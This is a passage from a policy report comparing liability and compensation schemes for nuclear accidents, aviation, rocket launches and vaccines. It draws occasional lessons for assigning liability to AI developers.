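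The utility collected far more than the public did. Its property insurers paid it $300 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion. The NRC has since required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating a damaged reactor.

Three Mile Island is good evidence that a prearranged scheme can pay evacuees quickly. The accident barely tested how the scheme would handle a disaster, because the reactor's containment held and very little radiation escaped.

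### Fukushima

Japan's law is simpler than America's. The operator alone is strictly liable, and its liability has no cap. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The law exempts operators from liability for damage caused by exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government did not apply the exemption. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), therefore owed the victims full compensation.

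TEPCO could not pay the compensation itself. Japanese law required only ¥120 billion of cover for the plant, and the company had net assets of roughly ¥2.5 trillion before the accident. By August 2026, it had received about ¥11.7 trillion to pay compensation, or $78 billion at 150 yen to the dollar (TEPCO, 2026). Only ¥188.9 billion came from indemnity contracts that the state had sold it before the accident. The other 98% came as grants from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, which Japan created in September 2011. TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026) describes the company's 171st request for funds, and TEPCO was still announcing new assistance in late November 2026.

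The state funds the grants with government bonds and pays the interest. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear utilities repay the principal through annual contributions. In the mid-2010s these came to ¥163 billion a year, about a third of it from TEPCO, which also owes a special contribution from its profits. The other utilities had no legal liability for Fukushima, so Japan in effect created a retrospective premium after the accident. Since 2020 electricity customers have also paid part of the cost through network charges, under a plan to raise ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years. The state took control of TEPCO in 2012 in exchange for ¥1 trillion of new capital.

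Victims have received a great deal of money this way. TEPCO's *Records of Applications and Payouts for compensation of Nuclear Damage* (2025) lists about 3.6 million compensation cases by April 2025. Businesses accounted for ¥7.4 trillion, including decontamination costs. People who left areas outside the official evacuation zones had received ¥447 billion in nearly two million cases, an average of about ¥225,000 ($1,500) per case. Other individuals had received ¥3.5 trillion, or about ¥3.1 million per case.

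The payments are nearly five times what the American scheme would provide for one accident. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit would rise to $47.8 billion if three reactors at one site released radiation, because each reactor would trigger its own round of premiums. That would still be well below Fukushima's damage to the public, which media reports put at more than $90 billion.

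Victims were compensated because the Japanese government decided to support TEPCO instead of letting it go bankrupt. Unlimited liability alone would not have been enough, since a utility with ¥2.5 trillion cannot pay ¥11.7 trillion. The lack of a cap may still have helped victims, because it left the government no obvious point at which to stop its support.

Unlimited liability also did not make TEPCO careful enough. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could reach the plant, but managers put off building defenses. TEPCO's behavior is consistent with the judgment-proof problem, though one case cannot show how much liability deters in general.

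### India lets operators recover from suppliers

India's 2010 law made the operator strictly liable up to Rs 1,500 crore, about $180 million, but also let the operator recover money from its suppliers. Toppo (2025), in *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, lists the grounds for recovery as a contract that allowed it, defective equipment or materials, and a deliberate attempt to cause damage. The defect ground was unusual because, under the Paris and Vienna conventions, a supplier of defective equipment owes the operator nothing for the victims' losses unless it agreed otherwise by contract.

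The economic case for India's rule is that a reactor maker can often prevent faults in its own design more cheaply than anyone else. The political case was that many Indians felt an American company had escaped lightly after the 1984 gas leak at its subsidiary's pesticide plant in Bhopal, which killed thousands of people.

Foreign suppliers and the Indian government announced at least six large projects after international rules on nuclear trade with India changed in 2008 (Kumar, 2026, *Can the Shanti Act kickstart India's nuclear renaissance?*). The French company Areva planned six 1,730-megawatt reactors at Jaitapur, but no American or French reactor has followed. *Back in Play*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes this to India's 2010 liability law, which vendors regarded as commercially unworkable. A 2015 insurance pool meant to take over the risk attracted little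 interest, because the insurance was expensive and suppliers still worried about what it left uncovered.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to liability. Kumar also points to local protests, and CSIS notes that new nuclear power in India costs more than solar power with storage. Russia's state-owned Rosatom did start new reactors at Kudankulam after the law took effect, perhaps because a state company is more willing than a private one to accept an open-ended risk. But the supplier provision was clearly a serious obstacle, since the vendors and two governments spent years trying to get around it.

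In December 2025 India replaced its nuclear liability law with the SHANTI Act, which lets private companies run reactors. The Act removes the operator's right to recover from suppliers for defective equipment, although an operator can still write such a right into its contracts. The operator's cap now ranges from Rs 100 crore to Rs 3,000 crore (about $12 million to $360 million), depending on the size of the plant. The largest cap is about one forty-fifth of the American figure. The central government pays above the operator's cap, up to 300 million special drawing rights, a unit of the International Monetary Fund, or somewhat over $400 million (Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, 2025). India can then draw on an international pool under the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (Norton Rose Fulbright, *SHANTI Act*). CSIS thinks the caps may be inadequate for a catastrophe and wants a dedicated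 fund above them.

It is too early to know whether the change will bring the vendors back. The government published draft rules for comment in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026). Rediff's *India eyes 30 GW private nuclear capacity by 2047* (2026) reports that the state-owned operator still runs all 24 reactors, and that the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission expects the first private operators in about five years.

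American suppliers could still have to pay for an accident abroad. All members of the supplementary convention contribute to its pool, and Congress decided that US nuclear suppliers, not taxpayers, would pay the American share. In early 2025 the Department of Energy was still working on the formula for dividing that cost among suppliers, and the industry had expressed concern about how it would do so.

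### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson say it lets the nuclear industry avoid the full cost of its worst accidents. The campaign group Environment America says in *Feds extend nuclear power subsidy* that taxpayers would have to pay for everything above the cap. But Congress could choose to pay nothing and leave the victims with the loss. Either way, someone outside the industry bears the risk, so reactor owners save the cost of insuring it.

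The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the saving at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They used insurers' premiums for the first layer and official estimates of the worst possible accident to infer how likely losses of each size were, then added up the expected losses above the cap. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation in a published comment, which reduced the estimate to about $2.3 million.

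The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) gave a still lower estimate of about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new plant. By then the cap had risen to more than $10 billion, so less of a large loss would exceed it. None of these figures is adjusted for later inflation. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the estimates range from more than a quarter of a cent to less than a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

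Some of the gap comes from the correction and the higher cap. The rest comes from uncertainty about the probability of a disaster, which is hard to infer from premiums for the first $500 million of cover. Suppose the worst accident would cost $90 billion, leaving $73.7 billion above today's cap. The expected uncovered loss per reactor per year is $737,000 if the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 per reactor, and $7.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had two disasters on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which suggests the higher probability. Engineers who model American plants generally estimate a much lower one, and Chernobyl's design was very different from that of American plants.

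These calculations compare the Act with a system in which reactor owners pay for all the damage they cause. Without the Act, though, an owner would pay only until it went bankrupt, and many would go bankrupt long before paying $16.3 billion. Victims of a $10 billion accident at a company worth $3 billion would be better off with the pool. Supporters also argue that the Act provides a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers. Both sides can be right, because the cap relieves the industry of part of its risk and the pool pays more than a single utility could.

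### Did the pool make reactors safer?

Each owner has a financial interest in how well the others run their reactors, because an accident at any of them could cost it $165.9 million for each reactor it owns. An owner can do little about this alone, so it needs someone with the power to inspect the other plants and make them improve.

Insurers may help make nuclear plants safer. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants and considers their findings when setting premiums. A second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers damage to the plants themselves. It is a mutual, owned by its policyholders (SWK, *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*), so the utilities it insures bear its losses. John Gudgel's *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2023) treats nuclear insurance as a case of insurers acting as private regulators.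 Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers are most likely to reduce harm when they cover outsiders' losses from catastrophic accidents, and favors a specialized mutual with a few large customers.

The liability premium is too small to explain much, however. At $45 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $1.1 million a day. Doubling the average premium for a single-reactor site would cost its owner roughly one day's revenue a year. American Nuclear Insurers can also lose at most $500 million in an accident, so it has much less reason to worry about whether an accident costs $1 billion or $15 billion.

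The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) probably mattered more. Utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know its grade. The grades also affect the premiums the property mutual charges.

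*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how this worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant, and Rees sees INPO as dependent on the NRC in this way.

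The timing also suggests that shared liability was not the main reason for INPO. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but the utilities set up INPO only after an accident frightened them four years later. They probably feared the public and political reaction most, since an accident at one utility could turn people against all of them even without Price-Anderson. After Fukushima, Japan took all its reactors offline, including those of utilities not involved in the accident. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running all year at $45 per megawatt-hour earns about $390 million, sixteen times the most that its owner would have to pay in retrospective premiums in a year.

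American reactors became more reliable after 1979. Emergency shutdowns fell from several per reactor each year to fewer than one. But the NRC also changed its rules in this period, requiring better operator training, redesigned control rooms and emergency plans, and it stationed inspectors at the plants. Every large reactor came under the NRC, INPO and the liability pool together, so no group of American plants had one without the others. We therefore cannot tell from the record how much each contributed, and Peach Bottom suggests that their combined effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects.

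Congress has relied on penalties rather than liability to promote safety where the government covers all of an operator's liability. The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear facilities for everything they owe, up to $16.6 billion. The law lets the department fine them for safety violations, and their managers and staff can face criminal penalties for knowingly and willfully breaking nuclear safety rules.

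## What have airlines, aircraft makers and rocket launches shown?

Aircraft accidents are common enough to study statistically, whereas serious reactor accidents are too rare for anyone to measure how liability affects them. Lawmakers have also applied very different liability rules to airlines, makers of small planes and rocket companies. The evidence on small planes is especially useful, because a 1994 law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in older American planes but left it in place for newer ones.

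### One payer for airline passengers

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 made airlines liable for injuries to passengers on international flights unless they could prove they had taken all necessary precautions. It also capped what they owed at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, about $8,300, to protect a young industry. Governments agreed to double the cap in 1955. In 1966, after the United States threatened to leave the treaty, airlines flying there accepted a limit of $75,000 and gave up the defense that they had been careful.

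The seemingly simple cap on compensation made bereaved families' cases harder to resolve, because they could recover more only by proving "wilful misconduct". Lawyers spent years arguing over what pilots had known. In December 1995 an American Airlines plane hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. A federal judge found wilful misconduct in 1997, but an appeals court overturned the finding in 1999.

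The Montreal Convention of 1999, which took effect in 2003, abolished the cap on airlines' liability for death and injury. Airlines now tell passengers this in a standard ticket notice from IATA (2024), their trade association. A passenger has to show that an accident on board, or while boarding or getting off, caused the injury. The airline is then strictly liable for the first 151,880 special drawing rights of damage. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, put this at about $202,500 in *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024). Above that amount, the airline can avoid liability by proving that it was not negligent, as the law firm Deneys explains, or that someone else was solely to blame.

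Suppose a faulty engine part causes a crash that kills a passenger, and the family's loss is $1 million. The airline owes the family the full $1 million unless it proves that it was not negligent or that the engine maker alone was at fault. Even if it proves this, it still owes $202,500.

Unlike Warsaw's cap, the strict layer also keeps up with inflation. It began at 100,000 special drawing rights, rose to 128,821 in December 2019 and reached its current level in December 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024).

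An airline that has compensated passengers can try to recover money from manufacturers and anyone else who contributed to the accident. American did this after the Cali crash, while the Warsaw rules still applied. Its pilots had entered the letter R into the navigation computer to select a beacon near the airport, but the computer selected one near Bogotá, and the autopilot turned the plane toward the mountains. In 2000 a jury assigned 75% of the fault to American, 17% to Jeppesen, which supplied the navigation database, and 8% to Honeywell, which made the computer. Dividing blame among a user, a data supplier and a computer maker was difficult, but the passengers' families could claim from the airline without doing so first.

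Passengers can claim most easily from the airline, but they can also sue others. The Montreal Convention governs only claims against airlines, so it doesn't protect manufacturers the way legal channeling protects a reactor's suppliers. Families of the 157 people killed when a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019 sued Boeing, which accepted liability in 2021.

Montreal also requires member countries to make their airlines carry adequate insurance. The American minimum for passengers is $300,000 multiplied by three-quarters of the seats, according to *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*, though an airline may set aside its own money instead. For a 200-seat plane, the minimum is $45 million, slightly more than the $40.5 million that the strict layer could cost the airline if the plane were full. That minimum would cover less than a quarter of the losses if every passenger died and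 each death caused $1 million of damage, but large airlines usually buy far more. They can buy this much partly because the number of seats limits how many passengers one crash can kill, whereas there is no such limit on how many people a faulty AI model could harm.

The Montreal Convention does not cover people on the ground, who rely on national law. The American insurance minimum for their injuries and property damage is only $20 million per aircraft.

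### Lawsuits over old planes

General aviation is civil flying other than scheduled airline service, and much of it involves small private planes. American manufacturers sold about 18,000 general aviation planes in 1978 but only 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes, and Piper went bankrupt. The industry's spending on product liability claims rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986.

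Planes last for decades, so a manufacturer could be sued over almost any plane it had ever built. Cessna, for example, had been making planes since 1927. Buyers of new planes had to cover the cost of claims over old ones, and each buyer's share grew as sales fell.

It is unclear how much of the decline was due to liability. *Planes, claims and automobiles* (Works in Progress, 2022) discusses a book in which J. Storrs Hall blames a growing aversion to risk and the lawsuits that came with it. But fuel was also expensive in the 1980s, interest rates were high, and buyers had many good used planes to choose from.

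In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars most suits against manufacturers over planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Each replacement part has its own 18-year limit. People injured on the ground and patients on medical flights can still sue, and a manufacturer loses its protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a defect that caused the accident.

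Lawsuits fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, according to Congress's auditors. Cessna started making piston planes again, and Piper came out of bankruptcy. But American manufacturers sold only about 2,800 general aviation planes in 2000, less than a sixth of the 1978 total. Old claims were probably a serious burden on the industry, but removing them did not bring back most of its lost sales.

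### Did accidents rise when manufacturers stopped paying?

The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok used the 18-year cutoff to study how liability affects the people who fly and maintain planes. Their paper *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) found that accidents became less likely when a plane lost its liability coverage. Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), puts the estimated drop at 13.6%.

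When a plane turns 18, its owner and passengers lose the right to sue the manufacturer, but the plane itself doesn't change, because the manufacturer usually decided on its design long before. This lets the researchers separate how owners and pilots respond from how manufacturers respond, which is usually impossible because both change their behavior at once.

Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 working paper details an earlier version, which estimated about 11%. They combined the federal aircraft register with accident records from 1982 to 2003, and mainly compared planes over and under 18 years old, before and after the Act. They adjusted for each plane's model, year of manufacture, use and type of owner, and for nationwide changes from year to year and the ordinary effects of aging. They also tried other comparisons.

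| Comparison in the working paper | Estimated change in the chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Planes over 18 against younger planes, before and after 1994 | down 11.2% |
| Planes passing their eighteenth birthday after 1994 | down 11.6% |
| Planes aged 19 against planes aged 17 | down 15.8%, but not statistically significant |
| The main comparison, as if the Act had passed in 1987 | no significant change |

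The test with a false date is useful because, if planes became safer at 18 years old for some unrelated reason, the same drop should have appeared before 1994. The estimate ranges from 10% to 19% in the main comparison, depending on how the researchers model aging.

Helland and Tabarrok think owners and pilots became more careful because they bore more of the cost of an accident. After the Act, owners retired more of their old planes, and pilots flew less at night. In their working paper, they also compared safety habits before and after the Act in accidents that investigators had blamed on weather alone, since those pilots should be more typical than pilots who crashed through carelessness. Seat-belt use rose by about 5 percentage points, filing of flight plans by 13 and inspections within the past year by 14.

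Some of these results are less convincing than others. The estimated 67% fall in night flying relies on a flight survey that ended in 1996. The working paper also found that nearly all the reduction was in minor accidents, which made up only 12% of the total. If its figures were right, minor accidents without mechanical failure had almost disappeared, and the researchers themselves thought this effect was too large. The published version found declines in both minor and major accidents without mechanical failure. This difference matters because a law that prevents only minor accidents saves few lives.

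The study shows that making a manufacturer pay can make the people who use its product less careful. It cannot show how the threat of lawsuits affects the design of new planes, because manufacturers could still be sued over a plane for its first 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok also point out that aviation is heavily regulated and its customers are unusually well informed. An AI developer can often update or withdraw a model long after release, so ending its liability could reduce safety by making it less likely to do so, an effect the aircraft study was designed to exclude.

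### Does product liability pay for itself?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) draw partly on evidence from aviation to argue that product liability is often not worth having for widely sold products. Customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, and regulators set safety standards, so liability can improve safety only where these fall short. Victims often have insurance already. Polinsky and Shavell doubt that such limited benefits justify the high legal costs.

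Polinsky and Shavell cite two studies of small planes, by Andrew Craig and Robert Martin. Manufacturers' liability costs rose about ninefold between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, yet the fatal accident rate did not fall faster. Martin found that the rate fell more steeply from 1950 to 1969 than from 1970 to 1989, after courts had adopted stricter liability.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, go further and conclude that liability made flying more dangerous. They argue that it made new planes so expensive that people kept flying old ones, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often. But they attribute a 90% drop in sales to liability costs, so their estimate is too high if fuel prices and the supply of used planes caused much of that drop.

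The law professors John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that aircraft are a poor guide to other products, because much of the technology that keeps a plane from crashing is the technology it needs to fly at all. They also point out that the studies test only a change from negligence to liability for defects, so the results can't show what would happen if a manufacturer owed nothing to people burned by a toaster it had designed carelessly.

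Goldberg and Zipursky also think liability, regulation and customers' choices reinforce one another. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that regulators then address and customers learn to avoid. They cite interviews from 1983 in which executives said liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, although they often could not tell from it what to change.

On compensation, they give the example of a driver whose defective brakes cause $100,000 of losses. His insurance covers $30,000. He settles for $60,000, pays his lawyer $20,000 and returns $10,000 to his insurer. He keeps $30,000, which is less than half of his uninsured loss, but he may need it badly.

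Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, reply that manufacturers can make planes safer in many ways, such as adding backup systems for landing gear or making planes harder to stall. They argue that if negligence liability had been encouraging such improvements, the stricter standard should have encouraged more. They also say they don't want to abolish liability for every widely sold product, and object that their critics ignore the cost of liability.

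The aviation studies give Polinsky and Shavell less support than they suggest. Accident rates may fall more slowly once engineers have made the easiest improvements, whatever the courts do. Stricter liability may also add little to safety when negligence law already requires the most important precautions. Hylton (2013) sensibly argues that economic theory can only identify the questions, and that judging the overall value of product liability requires evidence. That evidence is still thin, but it counts against assuming that higher damages must make products safer.

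Polinsky and Shavell accept that their argument is weaker, and the case for liability stronger, when the victims are strangers to the company. Buyers of planes have good reason to study safety records, but people living near a chemical plant cannot punish its owner by shopping elsewhere. The truckers in the warehouse incident were also strangers to the AI developer, since they had never chosen its model.

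### Rocket launches

In 1988 Congress divided the risk of commercial rocket launches into layers. The FAA estimates a launch's "maximum probable loss", the largest loss the launch could reasonably be expected to cause. For harm to outsiders, the FAA leaves out losses with less than a 1 in 10 million chance. The launch company must insure against outsiders' claims up to that estimate, but it doesn't have to buy more than $500 million of insurance, or more than it can get at a reasonable price. It must also insure government property at the launch site, for up to $100 million.

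If claims exceed the insurance, the government may pay up to about $4 billion more ($1.5 billion in 1988, adjusted for inflation). Congress has to approve the money, so this payment is not guaranteed. The launch company owes anything above that.

Suppose the FAA requires $200 million in insurance and a rocket causes $5 billion in damage to a refinery. The insurer pays $200 million, the government may pay $4 billion, and the launch company owes the remaining $800 million. If Congress refuses to pay, the company owes $4.8 billion and may go bankrupt. Other launch companies pay nothing, unlike the owners of other reactors after a nuclear accident.

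The government has its own reason to cover some of this risk. Under a 1972 treaty, a country is liable for damage that its space objects do on the ground in other countries, whether or not it was at fault. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million.

The American layers have never faced a disaster, so there is little evidence of how well they would compensate victims. They do show how insurance can be matched to the risk of each activity. A rocket flying over the ocean needs less cover than one passing near a city, and engineers can estimate the difference from the rocket's route, its failure record and the population below. Nobody can yet make a comparable calculation for a frontier model.

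The participants in a launch must also sign cross-waivers, which are promises not to sue one another. The launch company, the satellite owner and their contractors are each responsible for damage to their own property and injuries to their own employees, even if another participant caused the harm. The government waives claims for damage to its property beyond what the required insurance covers.

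These promises avoid much duplicate insurance. If ten contractors could each be sued over a $200 million satellite, each might buy $200 million of liability cover. With cross-waivers, the satellite's owner can buy a single policy. The companies also avoid a long dispute over which component failed first, when much of the evidence may be at the bottom of the ocean.

The drawback is that a launch company has less direct reason to protect its customer's satellite. Suppose a $1 million inspection would reduce the chance of losing the $200 million satellite by one percentage point. The inspection would save the satellite's owner or insurer $2 million in expected losses, but the launch company would receive none of that saving. The launch company still has some reason to inspect, because it could lose its own rocket and future business. Customers can also pay for extra inspections, and insurers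 can charge more to cover satellites on unreliable rockets.

In 2016 a SpaceX rocket exploded on its launch pad and destroyed Amos-6, a communications satellite worth about $200 million. Insurance covered the satellite, and SpaceX later launched another satellite for the same customer for free. Companies that expect to work together again can often settle a loss this way.

Bystanders did not agree to the launch, negotiate its price or sign a waiver, so they keep their right to sue and need the separate layers of insurance and public money. An AI developer and a deployer could similarly agree to bear their own losses, but that agreement would not cover the truckers' losses.

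### What made flying safer?

From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one passenger. Airlines were liable to their passengers throughout this period and long before, so there is no comparison group like the one in Helland and Tabarrok's study. The history of particular safety improvements is more informative.

Pilots flying working planes into the ground used to be a major cause of deaths. Oster et al. (2013) report that ground-proximity warning devices have almost eliminated these accidents among planes that carry them. The FAA began requiring the devices on large airliners after a 1974 crash near Washington. The plane that crashed at Cali had an early version, which gave the pilots only about 12 seconds' warning because it measured the distance to the ground directly below. The FAA later also required newer devices, which compare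 the plane's position with a map of the terrain ahead. Oster et al. also credit more reliable engines and better flight recorders, which help investigators find out what went wrong.

Software has to meet similar requirements. Under the DO-178C standard, developers document how each safety requirement leads to particular code and tests, so that regulators can audit the work. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rules have helped innovation by making liability less uncertain. That is plausible, though the paper does not measure the effect.

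American law keeps accident investigation apart from lawsuits. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aircraft accident, but lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages. NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976, and the FAA generally does not penalize people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Pilots and mechanics are more likely to describe their mistakes if they won't be punished for it, so people might learn less from accidents under a system that relied on liability alone.

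Regulation can also fail. The FAA had approved the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The prospect of paying damages did not prevent them either. American regulators then grounded the plane for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. A much smaller amount went to victims' families. Fear of another grounding probably gives a large aircraft maker a stronger reason to take care than fear of lawsuits from passengers.

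## What happened when vaccine and drug makers were given different rules?

American drug companies face different liability rules depending on what they sell. A child injured by a routine vaccine claims from a federal fund, while someone injured by a COVID-19 vaccine applies to a separate and far less generous program. Patients can sue the maker of a brand-name medicine over its warnings, but those who took a generic copy usually cannot. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates all of these products, so comparing them is a better way to learn about liability than comparing reactors with aircraft.

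### The vaccine that insurers refused

In February 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that scientists thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford wanted the whole country vaccinated, and Congress provided $135 million. On January 5, before the outbreak, a federal health official had warned that liability might drive vaccine makers out of business, according to the chronology in *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978). In mid-June the parent company of Parke-Davis, one of the four makers, told Ford that its insurer had withdrawn cover for the program. The other three had similar trouble, according to *Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations*.

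Insurers had reason to refuse coverage even if they didn't think the vaccine was dangerous. Among 200 million people, thousands fall ill every week for unrelated reasons. Many of them would blame the shot, and an insurer has to pay to defend even the suits it wins. A federal appeals court had also recently upheld a verdict for Anita Reyes, who caught polio as a baby shortly after receiving Wyeth's polio vaccine. The court held that Wyeth should have warned the family directly, and suggested that manufacturers should bear such losses as a cost of doing business (Engstrom 2015, *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*).

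In August Congress moved the liability to the government. Injured people could sue only the United States, which could then recover money from a maker that had been careless. About 45 million people had the shot before officials stopped the program in December. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a usually reversible paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated.

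By December 1978 people had filed more than 3,000 claims for a total of about $3.16 billion, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, Congress's auditors. The government had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. By then it had agreed that people with Guillain-Barré needed to prove only that the vaccine caused their illness, but even that could be hard to prove. One man fell ill sixteen weeks after his shot, and his whole trial was about whether that was too long for the vaccine to be the cause.

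The government eventually paid roughly $90 million in damages, or $2 for each person vaccinated. The manufacturers had eventually obtained $230 million of liability insurance, which would have more than covered that amount. The risk was uninsurable in June 1976 mainly because nobody could estimate it.

### The 1986 bargain

Makers of routine childhood vaccines faced similar trouble a few years later, mostly over DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A 1982 television documentary blamed DTP for brain damage. Engstrom reports that lawsuits over vaccine injuries rose from 24 in 1980 to 144 in 1985, and that the president of Lederle, a manufacturer, said claimants were demanding 200 times the company's yearly DTP sales. DTP's wholesale price rose more than 6,000% between 1970 and 1987, and the number of makers fell from eight to two.

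Some plaintiffs' lawyers suspected the manufacturers of exaggerating to win protection. Parents were unhappy with the courts too, because they often could not prove which company had made a dose or that the vaccine had caused the injury. Later research mostly indicated that DTP did not cause the permanent brain damage in question, so the courts may have been right to reject many of their claims, but the manufacturers still had to pay for the lawsuits.

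The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a no-fault fund. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for it, so the measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25. People with serious injuries file a petition against the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) instead of suing the manufacturer.

The Act settles causation mainly through the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists certain injuries for each vaccine and how soon after the shot they must appear. If a patient has anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, within four hours of a DTP shot, the law presumes that the shot caused it unless the government proves otherwise. Someone whose injury is not on the table must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused it.

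Eight special masters, who hear only vaccine cases, decide the petitions. They can award medical costs and lost earnings in full, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and a flat $250,000 for a death. Congress has never raised these amounts, and inflation has cut their value by about two-thirds. The fund pays the claimant's lawyer a reasonable hourly fee even if the claim fails, as long as it was brought in good faith.

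A claimant dissatisfied with the result can still sue the manufacturer, but on narrow grounds. For example, the Act presumes that a warning is adequate if it met FDA requirements. Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within a day of a DTP shot in 1992, when she was six months old. HHS removed her type of seizure disorder from the table a month before her family filed its petition, and a special master rejected the claim. Her parents then sued, arguing that the manufacturer could have sold a safer design. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

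The ruling removed an option that few people had used. Government lawyers told the Court that 99.8% of successful claimants had accepted their awards, and Engstrom finds that nearly all unsuccessful claimants gave up too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, worried about prevention. She argued that the FDA checks whether a vaccine is safe and effective but does not make companies look for a better one, so after the ruling nobody would make them look.

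The record only partly supports her concern. American infants were switched to a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in the late 1990s, when few vaccine cases reached ordinary courts, although Japan had made the switch in 1981. The first rotavirus vaccine left the market in 1999, about a year after its approval, because of cases of bowel obstruction found through a federal reporting system. Regulators and public health officials drove both changes. Protection from lawsuits also did not guarantee supply. In 2001 and 2002 the United States ran short of vaccines against eight of eleven childhood diseases, largely because of production problems and companies leaving the market.

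### How well the fund has paid

The program had received 30,096 petitions by August 2026, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the HHS agency that runs it. It had decided 26,670 and compensated almost exactly half of those. Claimants had received $5.02 billion, an average of about $378,000 per award.

The overall success rate is misleadingly low because it includes more than 5,000 petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. The special masters rejected that theory in test cases, and large studies have found no link. In recent years most claimants have won. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,713 decisions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85% of them with compensation. A payment doesn't always mean that a vaccine did harm, because HRSA says about 60% of compensation comes from settlements in which the government did not accept that the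 vaccine was the cause.

The tax has been enough to fund the program, even though manufacturers had once said they could not afford to stay in business. Between 2006 and 2024, they distributed 5.65 billion doses of covered vaccines in the United States, and the program spent about $3.7 billion, or about 66 cents per dose.

The program is also cheaper to run than the courts, though less so than it used to be. Over its lifetime it has paid claimants' lawyers 13 cents for every dollar it paid claimants, compared with estimates of a dollar or more in total legal costs for ordinary lawsuits. The 13 cents excludes the cost of the government's lawyers and the special masters. The figure rose from 10 cents in fiscal 2015 to 45 in fiscal 2025. A small claim can need nearly as much legal work as a large one, and the average award fell from about $402,000 to $138,000 over the same decade because most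 claims now come from adults with less severe injuries after flu shots.

The biggest disappointment has been how slowly cases are decided. The law gives special masters 240 days to decide, excluding time when a case is suspended, and Engstrom reports that they met this deadline in fewer than 5% of cases. Petitions filed between 1999 and early 2014 took about five and a half years on average, while ordinary injury suits that reached judgment took about two. HRSA now puts the average at two to three years. Annual petitions rose from 386 in fiscal 2011 to 1,300 in fiscal 2025.

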